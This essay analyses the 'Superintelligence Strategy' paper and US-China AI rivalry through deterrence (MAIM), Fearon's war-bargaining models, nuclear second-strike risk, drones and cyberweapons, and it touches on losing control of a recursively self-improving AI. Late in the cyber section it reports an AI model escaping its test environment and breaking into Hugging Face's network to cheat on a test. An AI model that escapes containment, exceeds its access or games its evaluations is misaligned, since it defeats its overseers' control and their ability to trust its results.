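# Can US–China AI rivalry be kept to economic and military competition instead of a race to superintelligence?

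## What does the Superintelligence Strategy propose?

American and Chinese companies compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, both countries' armed forces are putting AI into drones and war planning, and both governments spend heavily to secure the specialised chips on which AI runs. Many AI researchers expect the work on better models to lead eventually to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that the two countries go on competing over chips, armies and economic growth. To deter each other from trying to reach superintelligence first, each would threaten to sabotage the other's project.

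### The authors and the plans they rejected

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang posted the paper on 7 March 2025 and revised it on 14 April. Hendrycks directed the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Schmidt had run Google and then led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose 2021 final report predicted that AI would change warfare in every domain. Gizmodo reported that he had also begun building a company to make attack drones for Ukraine. Wang was founder and chief executive of Scale AI, which sells data and software for AI. Two days before the paper was posted, Scale AI announced in *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) that it had a Pentagon contract to bring AI agents into military planning.

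So two of the three had a business in the competition that the paper would leave open. Schmidt's grew quickly. By July, his firm Swift Beat was to supply hundreds of thousands of drones that year, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025). These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are relevant to the paper's claim that military adoption of AI is essential.

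*Superintelligence Strategy* argues against a government push for superintelligence modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A commission of the US Congress had proposed such a push in November 2024 (Semafor (2025), *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence*). The idea had support in Washington. The Trump administration had announced a $500 billion investment in AI infrastructure, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had spoken of "a new Manhattan Project" which the United States would win (Nolan (2025), *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*). But the American lead looked smaller after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Hendrycks told the legal scholar Kevin Frazier in a podcast interview that a plan to race ahead no longer looked robust when neither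 side could count on a substantial lead (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025), *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*).

Hendrycks and colleagues call this plan the monopoly strategy, because one project would gain sole control of the most advanced AI. They object mainly because of what China would do while the project was under way. Satellites would spot the datacentre, and other governments would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared to a site in the desert. The plan "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" (the death of everyone). Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would attack the project long before it finished.

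Superintelligence Strategy also rejects two other approaches. A hands-off strategy would require no tests for weapons capabilities, place no export controls on chips, and let developers publish their trained models freely. The paper considers this hardly a security strategy, because terrorists and hostile states would get whatever American companies can build. A moratorium would stop AI development, either immediately or when tests find a hazardous capability such as expert hacking. The paper objects that armed forces want those capabilities, and that each side, unable to check on the other, would suspect it of continuing in secret and do the same.

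That last objection could seem to count against their own plan as well, since a state has to detect a forbidden project before it can threaten it. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), a post announcing the paper (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Hendrycks responds by suggesting that states could use their ability to damage one another's projects as leverage to demand inspections, which a voluntary pause would not give them.

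### What the threat of sabotage should prevent

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that superintelligence, if it comes, will come through an "intelligence recursion": fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design the next generation, rather than AI that assists human researchers. In the interview, Hendrycks imagines a company copying a single AI that does first-rate AI research. By his figures, OpenAI had perhaps 200 researchers in early 2025. Copying such an AI would give it 100,000, each working around the clock at 100 times human speed. The actual gain could be far smaller and still matter a great deal, because even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.

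According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the state running the recursion either loses control of what it has built, which endangers all states, or keeps control and can use it against its rivals. A rival has reason to stop the project in both cases, so it does not need to know which will happen. A government that thinks fears of runaway AI are overblown can therefore still find the argument persuasive.

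A state that kept control of a superintelligence would gain a strategic monopoly, a position in which it could impose its will on all other states, including nuclear powers. Hendrycks grants in the announcement that this probably requires undermining mutual assured destruction, the condition in which no nuclear power dares strike first because the victim could still retaliate, and calls that "a high bar". In the interview's examples, a superintelligence might find a way to make the oceans transparent, so that submarines carrying nuclear missiles could not hide, track mobile launchers on land, or design a missile defence that works. Any of these would weaken a rival's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Superintelligence Strategy also allows for a lesser advantage, subnuclear dominance, in which a state can subdue its rivals by other means while their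 nuclear deterrent stays intact.

The first part of the strategy is deterrence, directed at these dangers. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, a deliberate echo of the nuclear acronym MAD. Under MAIM, states don't start AI projects that threaten their rivals' survival because they expect those rivals to sabotage them. The ladder of possible responses runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on datacentres and then wider hostilities. Hendrycks thinks cyberattacks on a datacentre or the power plant beside it would be enough, and that physical strikes would be "pretty needless". To keep a crisis from escalating, the paper proposes that states communicate the ladder clearly in advance, build datacentres far from cities, and allow some view into what happens inside them.

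It is unclear how far MAIM describes the world and how far it recommends a change to it. The abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* says MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers. In the interview two weeks later, Hendrycks said he was describing where the world might be at some later point, and that he did not think the idea had been on China's radar. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* (2025), a short statement of the strategy by Hendrycks and Schmidt in Time, says MAIM becomes the default "as nations wake up to this possibility". The summary in Hendrycks's announcement says states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects, while the later text says they "may threaten to sabotage" them, and an appended set of questions and answers says the paper is not advocating attacks. MAIM is probably best read as a forecast about incentives with recommendations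 attached. Much of the criticism of the paper concerns whether the threat would be believed.

### What states may still compete over

The second part, nonproliferation, aims to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other actors whom threats do not deter. Superpowers are mainly partners in this effort. Hendrycks told Frazier that an AI with expert knowledge of virology is very risky in the hands of a terrorist group but of limited interest to a superpower, and neither Washington nor Beijing gains if it spreads. An AI that can find nuclear submarines, by contrast, is of little use to a terrorist but alarming to a nuclear state. Hendrycks therefore often prefers to discuss specific capabilities, which arrive at different times, rather than "artificial general intelligence", a term whose meaning keeps shifting.

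The measures come in three groups. Compute security means knowing where high-end AI chips are and stopping smugglers, much as governments track fissile material. The chips cost $30,000 or more apiece, which makes tracking them more feasible. Information security means guarding the weights of the most advanced models, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who obtained the weights and had enough chips could run the model. AI security covers safeguards inside AI companies, such as systems that detect and refuse requests for help with a bioweapon.

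The third part, competitiveness, covers most of the competition that the strategy tolerates: AI chip production and the military and economic use of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to secure their supply of drones and to bring AI into command and control and cyber operations, carefully and under human oversight. They urge the United States to make advanced AI chips at home, because the supply chain ends in Taiwan and a Chinese invasion or blockade would cut it. They also favour easier immigration for AI scientists. They propose that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf) operate under legal rules in the spirit of existing law, such as the standard of care expected of a reasonable person. Finally, they advise governments to protect political stability by improving their own decisions and softening the disruption from rapid automation.

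The strategy's proposals differ in how much they involve competing with China. Legal duties for AI agents involve little competition, and both countries could adopt them without either losing anything. Chips are a direct contest. Hendrycks described the two countries as roughly level on models and data, with China somewhat ahead on energy, and named chips as the main American advantage. He put Chinese spending on domestic chip-making at about $50 billion a year, and cited forecasts of a 20 percent or higher chance that China invades Taiwan within the decade. Because the American advantage in chips depends on Taiwan, competition over chips is tense, even if it is better than a race to superintelligence.

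### "Other arenas"

Superintelligence Strategy rests its whole division between kinds of competition on a sentence in its passage on information security, which tells superpowers to "channel their competition into other arenas". The paper recommends that AI companies protect their models against terrorists and disloyal insiders, but it is much less supportive of security that would keep out a superpower. Hendrycks argued in the interview that such security would take years and would mean either dismissing the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at American companies or putting everyone through a security clearance. (Dismissing them would also conflict with the paper's advice to welcome foreign scientists.) Tighter security might also make matters worse, since rivals who cannot see each other's projects will fear the worst about them. Hendrycks pointed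 to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed mutual inspection for the sake of stability. The paper's advice to compete in other arenas makes sense under these conditions, because a state whose rival can read its research has little hope of keeping a lead in models and better prospects in things that are hard to steal, such as a working chip factory.

Superintelligence Strategy returns to this idea in its conclusion, stating that strategic competition "channels great-power rivalry into increasing power and resilience" and comparing it with the American policy of containment in the Cold War. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that instead of competing to have superintelligence first, states can compete in robotics, in making AI chips, "in drones or what have you". As a precedent, Hendrycks cited the later Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union remained rivals in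 most things but had stopped trying to regain a nuclear monopoly. Hendrycks assumes that companies will move as fast as they can and will not halt voluntarily, so that any restraint has to come from states.

This argument combines two claims. The first is that rivalry blocked in one arena will move into the others, and the second is that it does less harm there.

Superintelligence Strategy includes a table in its competitiveness chapter that matches threats to responses. If AI shifts the basis of economic power, so that a country with more chips can outproduce one with more workers, the response is to compete by building chips and putting AI to use. Deterrence is the response when AI might yield a superweapon or a state might lose control of a recursion, and nonproliferation is the response to rogue actors. On this scheme, the United States should answer a Chinese lead in factory robots by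 building better robots, without considering sabotage, and should threaten sabotage only for dangers such as a Chinese recursion.

The table sorts threats, but a single technology can be involved in several of them. The same AI chip can run a logistics firm's software and an intelligence recursion on the same day, and nonproliferation is also supposed to keep such chips from terrorists. A datacentre full of them therefore belongs under all three responses until somebody knows what it is for. The plan needs some way for a government to tell, in time to respond, when a rival has gone from the economic use of AI to a superintelligence bid.

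In Superintelligence Strategy, the standoff is not meant to last forever. The paper objects to one state rushing through a recursion under pressure to accept risks it would otherwise refuse. Its conclusion suggests that if the tolerated competition makes countries richer, leaders will see more to gain from trade with one another and relations may ease. States could then begin a "slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion", with a low tolerance for risk and negotiated sharing of the benefits, and reach superintelligence together. Hendrycks mentioned the same possibility in the interview and placed it "much later on".

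## Why would rivalry over chips, armies and economic growth be safer than a race to superintelligence?

Hendrycks and colleagues never set out in one place why states should tolerate one kind of rivalry and threaten sabotage over the other. The parts of the argument are scattered over several chapters, and together they come to roughly this:

1. Gains from using AI in factories and armies come slowly, and a rival can answer them by doing the same.
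2. A lead in superintelligence could come suddenly and last for good.
3. A race to superintelligence pushes governments to accept a higher risk of losing control of the AI.
4. States will put up with slow losses that they can answer, but will fight to prevent a sudden and permanent one.

If all four hold, competition over chips, armies and growth is less likely to end in war or catastrophe.

The support for step 1 is mostly historical. Britain fielded the first tanks in the First World War, but Germany made better use of them in the Second. Likewise, even if a superintelligence designed a working missile defence, the country that owned the superintelligence would still need the industry to build the defence. But Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that AI could automate work much faster than the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps too fast for workers to retrain. If adoption can happen that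 quickly, a rival has less time to respond than is assumed in step 1.

Step 2 depends on an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues think the first state to complete one might keep its advantage "for years—or indefinitely", and compare that state to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

Step 3 does not depend on anyone going to war. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a 10 percent or higher chance of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. They compare this with the first atomic test, when some Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of that at three in a million.

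Step 4 is the hardest to establish from history. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so the examples show that governments and their advisers feel tempted to attack preventively but can resist.

### Why a state might attack while it still can

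*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives a better reason to believe step 4, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite it. War harms both sides, so there should be some settlement that each would prefer to fighting. Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach it. They may misjudge each other, since both have an incentive to bluff about their strength and resolve. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep a deal that nobody will enforce. Fearon calls the second problem a commitment problem and uses it to explain preventive war, in which a country attacks now because it expects to be weaker later.

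A declining state can start a war even if neither side is greedy or mistaken. Before 1914, German leaders watched Russia's military power grow. Russia might have wished to promise that it would not push too hard against Austria-Hungary in the Balkans once it was stronger. But Germany could not have relied on that promise, because a stronger Russia would have had good reason to break it. On Fearon's account, a declining state may attack because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be attacked.

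In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, divide something worth 1 in every period. Each period, A demands a share, and B either accepts or goes to war. Whoever wins a war takes everything from then on. A's chance of winning is p1 in the first period and rises to p2 from the second onward. B loses a one-off amount, c, if it goes to war. Both states value a gain in the next period at δ times the same gain now, so if δ = 0.9, it is worth 90 percent as much.

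If B fights at once, it can expect

(1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − c

If B waits, A will use its new strength to demand as much as B will bear without fighting, which is p2 + c(1 − δ) in each later period. The most A can do to buy B off is to demand nothing in the first period. B's best peaceful outcome is therefore to have everything now and the leftovers afterwards:

1 + δ(1 − p2 − c(1 − δ))/(1 − δ)

B attacks if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and cancelling terms leaves Fearon's condition:

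δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

Roughly, B attacks if it is about to lose a lot of power compared with what a war would cost it.

Suppose that δ = 0.9, c = 0.2 and p1 = 0.50, so the two states start out evenly matched. Fighting now is worth 4.8 to B. If A's chance of winning is about to rise to 0.55, the best peaceful outcome is worth 4.87, and B keeps the peace. If it is about to rise to 0.95, peace is worth only 1.27 and B attacks. The threshold is a p2 of about 0.56. (It would be 0.58 if B had to pay the cost of the war in every later period.)

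In an invented example where the same shift happens gradually, A's chance of winning rises by five points in each of nine periods, from 0.50 to 0.95, and B never gains by attacking. A first demands only 7 percent of what they are dividing, then asks for five points more each period until it reaches 47 percent. Once its rise is complete, it demands 97 percent, because B has no further decline to be compensated for. B ends up as badly off as it would after the sudden rise, but A has had time to compensate it along the way.

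Some of Fearon's assumptions fit AI badly. In his model, both states know how strong each will be and when, but nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive. The model also assumes that the winner of a war keeps its gains forever, whereas wrecking a datacentre only delays a project. The attacker might have to do it again a year later, which makes attacking less attractive than the model suggests. Fearon also doubts that preventive motives are usually enough to start a war, though he thinks they made Berlin more willing to risk one in 1914.

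A rising state may also be able to avoid an attack. Fearon notes that it can do this by giving up or limiting the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let rivals take territory to match their own gains. A state that limited its own AI project would be doing something similar, provided its rivals could see the limits.

### Large and sudden shifts

Fearon's condition applies equally whether A's new strength comes from an army, an economy or a computer program. One of his own examples is economic. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but Fearon argues that the United States fought over Kuwait to stop Iraq from dominating the oil market, which would have given Iraq leverage over a country that depended on oil.

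So the theory supports step 4, but not a line between economic and military competition and superintelligence. A sudden chip monopoly could be a reason for war, while a superintelligence project that gained power gradually might not be. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", since a disadvantage could be that large well short of superintelligence.

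Robert Powell extended the theory to shifts over many periods. His *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that bargaining breaks down if the amount a rising state could secure by fighting grows, in a single period, by more than the two sides would save by staying at peace. In the paper's version for preventive war, fighting destroys a fraction d of everything at stake. If the states care almost as much about the future as the present, war follows when the rising state's chance of winning increases by more than d/(1 − d) in one period. That means a jump of more than 25 percentage points if fighting would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, while no jump is large enough if it would destroy half.

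A full nuclear war between the United States and China would surely destroy more than half of what was at stake, so on this model both should prefer almost any peace. The more likely danger is an attack that a government expects to do little damage. If it thought it could settle the matter with a strike that destroyed only 5 percent of what was at stake, a jump of a little over five percentage points would be enough to justify the strike.

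Powell also looked at bargaining over things that are a source of power, such as strategic territory. If each small concession changes the military balance only slightly, the states in the model never fight. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, shifts the balance abruptly. States also bargain over advanced chips, which are a source of power too, so the risk of war over them in this model depends largely on whether a single batch could cause such a shift.

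Slow shifts are safer in these models, but Krainin (2015) found that even relatively slow ones can cause preventive war if they persist, sometimes after a delay. The starting position matters too. In Fearon's model, with the same δ and c as before, a five-point rise doesn't cause war when A starts at 0.50 but does when A starts at 0.05, because B already has nearly everything and A has almost nothing to offer B to prevent a war. This is a reason to worry that a dominant country might attack a much weaker rival that begins to catch up.

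### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

Supporters of a race to superintelligence usually accept step 2, and conclude that their own country has to get there first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who accepts it should draw the opposite conclusion. (Hendrycks and colleagues thank Katzke for contributing to their draft, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent.)

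A race makes sense, they argue, only if superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and know this. That advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence and come from a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But if so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before it was finished. The United States could avoid this danger only if China didn't understand the stakes, couldn't find out about the project, or thought it had a good chance of winning. If China didn't understand the stakes, there would be no race to win. A project of that size would be hard to hide, as Hendrycks and colleagues also argue. And if China thought it could win, the race would be too close for either side to risk slowing down for safety.

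Security good enough to stop Chinese spies from stealing the research would keep the American lead from disappearing, but it would also give China more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman expect an attacker to try to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and they cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion from Fearon's theory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

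Winning a race to superintelligence would also endanger the winner. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it, and a sudden leap in capability would leave them little time to develop ways of controlling it. If they did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American project to protect liberal democracy from China could end it in the United States.

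Even so, a government might race because it expects its rival to. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider losing control as bad as China building superintelligence, they will build it. But if they see only a 5 percent chance that China will build it, they will hold back. Katzke and Futerman therefore call this a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would do better to race whatever the other did.

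They illustrate this with a simple game. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has at least a one-in-nine chance of doing the same, so inspections could be far from perfect. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If leaders valued that at 9 instead of 2, they would need to be at least 50 percent confident in their rival, and above 10 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A president who was sure that American engineers could control a superintelligence might well put the value that high. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

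Katzke and Futerman agree with Hendrycks and colleagues that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. They expect the benefits of gradual progress to spread across borders, so a country can stay competitive without being at the frontier. They also say that if one state did gradually pull ahead, the others would notice and could intervene long before its advantage was decisive. That makes a decisive advantage less likely, but slow progress could also provoke the sort of attack that tolerating competition is supposed to avoid.

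### Would superintelligence be decisive?

Thirty years after his article on war, Fearon challenged step 2 in a chapter for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. The research organisation RAND and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania commissioned the volume. Fearon doubts that artificial general intelligence, a term he uses broadly enough to include superintelligence, would let any country conquer a nuclear-armed one.

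Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. An AI would change this only if it enabled a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

Fearon's chapter gives reasons to doubt that either a disarming strike or missile defence would work. A disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, and nobody could test it beforehand. The other side could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or move its submarines into large lakes where enemy ships can't follow. A country that feared missile defences would stop its missiles could smuggle bombs into its rival's territory instead. Russia has already developed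 a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of nuclear weapons, though he considers mind control on that scale fanciful.

If Fearon is right, the case for a race is much weaker, and so is the case for attacking a rival's project. The case for tolerating competition is stronger, because he thinks that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country safely invade a nuclear power. That is a better reason for the United States and China to tolerate each other's growth than the history of tanks. But their nuclear weapons protect their own survival, not everything they might fight over. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that AI could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on the island.

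Fearon's argument also does not refute step 3. An AI that escaped its makers' control could be a disaster even if it would never have won them a war, and Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that are themselves a threat to security. He is more worried about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and he thinks the two governments could cooperate on that problem.

Most of Fearon's countermeasures would take time to put in place. He says it would help if the defender had time to adjust, and he expects some delay before an attacker can use a new weapon, because it has to go through design, production and training first. This is persuasive for a missile shield but less so for a cyberattack on military communications, where there may be little or nothing to build. Fearon is also unsure whether AI could disable a rival's systems without warning.

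Leaders may also not believe him. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. The same is true of Fearon's 1995 model in practice, since governments can only act on their own estimates of p1 and p2. If Chinese leaders thought an American project was about to make their missiles useless, they would have the same reason to attack it even if the project was bound to fail.

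## Can economic or military dominance through AI be destabilizing without superintelligence?

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats drones and cyberweapons both as threats and as ways for states to compete. In their chapter on threats, Hendrycks and colleagues list "next-generation drones" as a possible superweapon, along with an AI cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, and either could bring subnuclear dominance. In their chapter on competitiveness, they advise states to secure a supply of drones and to use AI in offensive cyber operations.

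Hendrycks and colleagues may mean that only ordinary drones are acceptable. But a state that follows the advice and improves its drones every year can't know which year's model will alarm its rival enough to attack. They also expect superpowers to refuse a large disadvantage in AI but don't say how large, so an economic or military lead in AI could provoke the same conflict as a bid for superintelligence.

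On Fearon's account, the threat of a sudden loss of power gives a state reason to attack early. A rival without superintelligence could still pose that threat by putting the state's nuclear weapons at risk, gaining a crushing advantage in conventional or cyber war, or growing its economy too fast for the state to catch up.

### How AI could weaken a second strike

A nuclear power deters attack as long as enough of its weapons would survive to do unacceptable damage in return. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways an attacker could prevent that retaliation. It could destroy the whole arsenal at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike, cut the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles launched in response.

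Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help by combining signals that mean little separately, such as a faint sound on sonar, the slight magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and a possible wake in a satellite radar image. Software trained on enough of this data might recognise a submarine that a human analyst would miss, and underwater drones could then follow it. On land, Russia and China keep some of their missiles on trucks that hide under netting, under bridges and in tunnels. An attacker would look for these in a similar way, by combining evidence from satellite pictures and intercepted signals.

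None of this requires superintelligence. Winter-Levy was describing an extension of what navies already do, and he treated the possibility that AI might invent an entirely new method as a separate matter.

The attacker would have to find nearly everything, though. Suppose a country hides 100 launchers, and its enemy has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average five survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.6 percent. At 99 percent per launcher, the attacker gets them all in 37 percent of attempts. Even at 99.9 percent, about one attempt in ten fails. (These invented figures assume that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. In practice, a good disguise might save all of them, and a flaw in their shared radio system might betray all of them.)

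Missile defence becomes much more useful to an attacker after such a strike. A shield that stops nine missiles in ten is nearly worthless against several hundred, because dozens would still get through. But if a first strike has left only five launchers with one missile each, the same shield has about a 59 percent chance of stopping all five. Mediocre sensors and a mediocre shield are therefore more threatening together than either is alone. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the superpowers limited missile defences by treaty during the Cold War because a good shield might have tempted its owner to strike first.

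An attack on communications would add to the effect. Even if hackers only delayed the order to retaliate by an hour, the attacker would have that hour to look for the launchers it had missed.

### Would the weapons survive anyway?

Winter-Levy thinks submarines will stay hard to find. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean with underwater drones that have little endurance and can't easily communicate without revealing their location. It would also have to put some sensors in waters where the other side could sabotage them. Russia and China keep their submarines fairly close to home, where they can protect them with their own sensors. A defender can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine would ruin the attack. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick,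 who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

AI could also improve military deception. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND study by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), examines the contest between hiding and finding. ScienceBlog's summary of the study, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, describes its proposal for "fog of war machines", AI systems that would coordinate decoys, send fake radio traffic, and move real forces while no satellite was overhead. They might occasionally reveal a real unit to add to the confusion. Successful military deception has often depended on a few talented amateurs, but software could do it continuously.

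Heitzenrater and colleagues also have a mathematical argument for the hider. Combining data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to be fast in every case. More computing power doesn't remove the difficulty, because the hider can add more decoys. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because computers often find good answers to NP-hard problems in practice, such as planning delivery routes. The more convincing part of the argument is that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have.

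Some history supports the other side. According to the essay *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, the United States became much better at tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War than most scholars believe. Winter-Levy acknowledged that the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines quite well between the 1960s and the 1980s. The submarines were noisy, and to reach the open ocean they had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. So a nuclear power's submarines can become vulnerable for years, and AI might bring such a period back. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could do so. But the American advantage never led to a first strike, probably in part because tracking most of an enemy's submarines isn't enough.

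Lalwani doubted that an American president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. That makes a deliberate first strike unlikely, but it would do little to reassure Beijing, because Chinese leaders would need only a suspicion to start taking precautions, not the near certainty a president would need to order an attack. China also has fewer weapons to spare, since its arsenal is much smaller than America's.

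Some of those precautions are harmless, such as building quieter submarines, but others are dangerous. A government that expects to lose its communications might let local commanders launch without orders, and one that expects to lose its missiles might plan to fire them at the first warning. LawAI, a research institute, predicts in a commentary that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) put countries' ability to threaten a nuclear strike in doubt, they would adopt high-risk strategies to keep it. They could well do so years before anyone could disarm them, and the sensors that frightened them could be part of the military adoption of AI that *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends.

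Automated systems could also start a war that nobody intended. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions the fear of "flash wars", in which two sides' automated systems respond to each other before anyone can intervene. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is more optimistic, at least about the near-term risk of AI starting a nuclear war. The United States and China have agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which helps, but a human can still decide to use them after trusting a computer's false alarm.

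### Drones and hacking

Most military uses of AI have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Besides hiding versus finding, Heitzenrater and colleagues looked at quantity versus quality, centralised versus decentralised command, and cyber offence versus cyber defence.

To assess quantity, Heitzenrater and colleagues used Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War era. It treats a force's strength as the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. In one example that ScienceBlog recounts, 300 excellent autonomous jets, which can destroy nine enemy aircraft for every jet lost, face 950 cheap drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. The researchers think a ninefold advantage in quality is probably about the most anyone can hope for against a sophisticated opponent.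 The German Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51 Mustang in 1945, and three times as many Mustangs as Me 262s would have cancelled it out.

Large air fleets used to be expensive because every aircraft needed a trained pilot. Heitzenrater and colleagues estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. At that price, 950 robotic fighters would cost about as much as 200 J-20s, so a robotic fleet could be larger than a crewed one and still cost less.

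Cheap drones therefore favour whichever country can make the most of them. The advantage could be large, but a country has to build the factories and then the drones, and its rival can watch this happen and build more of its own. Heitzenrater and colleagues also think success will depend heavily on whether armed forces can reorganise, which rarely happens quickly. For example, they expect that even with AI, headquarters will still set the goals and local units will still decide how to reach them, because each will know things the other doesn't.

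Even a huge conventional advantage has less effect on a nuclear-armed opponent than on other opponents. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and that American conventional forces are far superior, yet the United States can't make Russia give way on anything Russia would risk nuclear war over. He called this a balance of nerves rather than a balance of power. A lead in drones would matter more in a limited war, such as one over Taiwan, where both sides would hope to avoid the use of nuclear weapons.

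Cyberweapons are more worrying than drones because a state can develop them in secret and use them without warning. Experts disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that they also disagree about which side has had the advantage in the past, though scholars seem to lean towards attackers. Heitzenrater and colleagues think AI could help defenders by writing software with fewer flaws, but that an attacker who took over the AI monitoring a network might gain control of the whole network.

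Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that AI will benefit attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term. It describes an AI model that escaped from its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into the network of the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to detect the intrusion almost immediately. A power station may not defend itself as well. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that operators of critical infrastructure sometimes leave known flaws unrepaired for years or decades, because the equipment has to keep running or the software's developer no longer exists.

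If attackers do benefit first, the most dangerous time would come soon after one country got a much better AI hacker than any other country's. That country would also struggle to bargain with this advantage. A government can show off new drones without making them less useful, but if it revealed how it could black out Shanghai, China could fix the weaknesses it planned to exploit. Its rivals would therefore have to guess what it could do, and Fearon's work gives reason to think that such guesses can lead to war.

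### When growth rates diverge

Machines still need people to run them, and a country can't quickly produce more people. AI could loosen that limit. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "turning capital into labor", in which a country buys chips, runs AI workers on them, and spends the proceeds on more chips. If AI could do most jobs, including physical ones through robots, the workforce could grow as fast as the country could build hardware and power stations.

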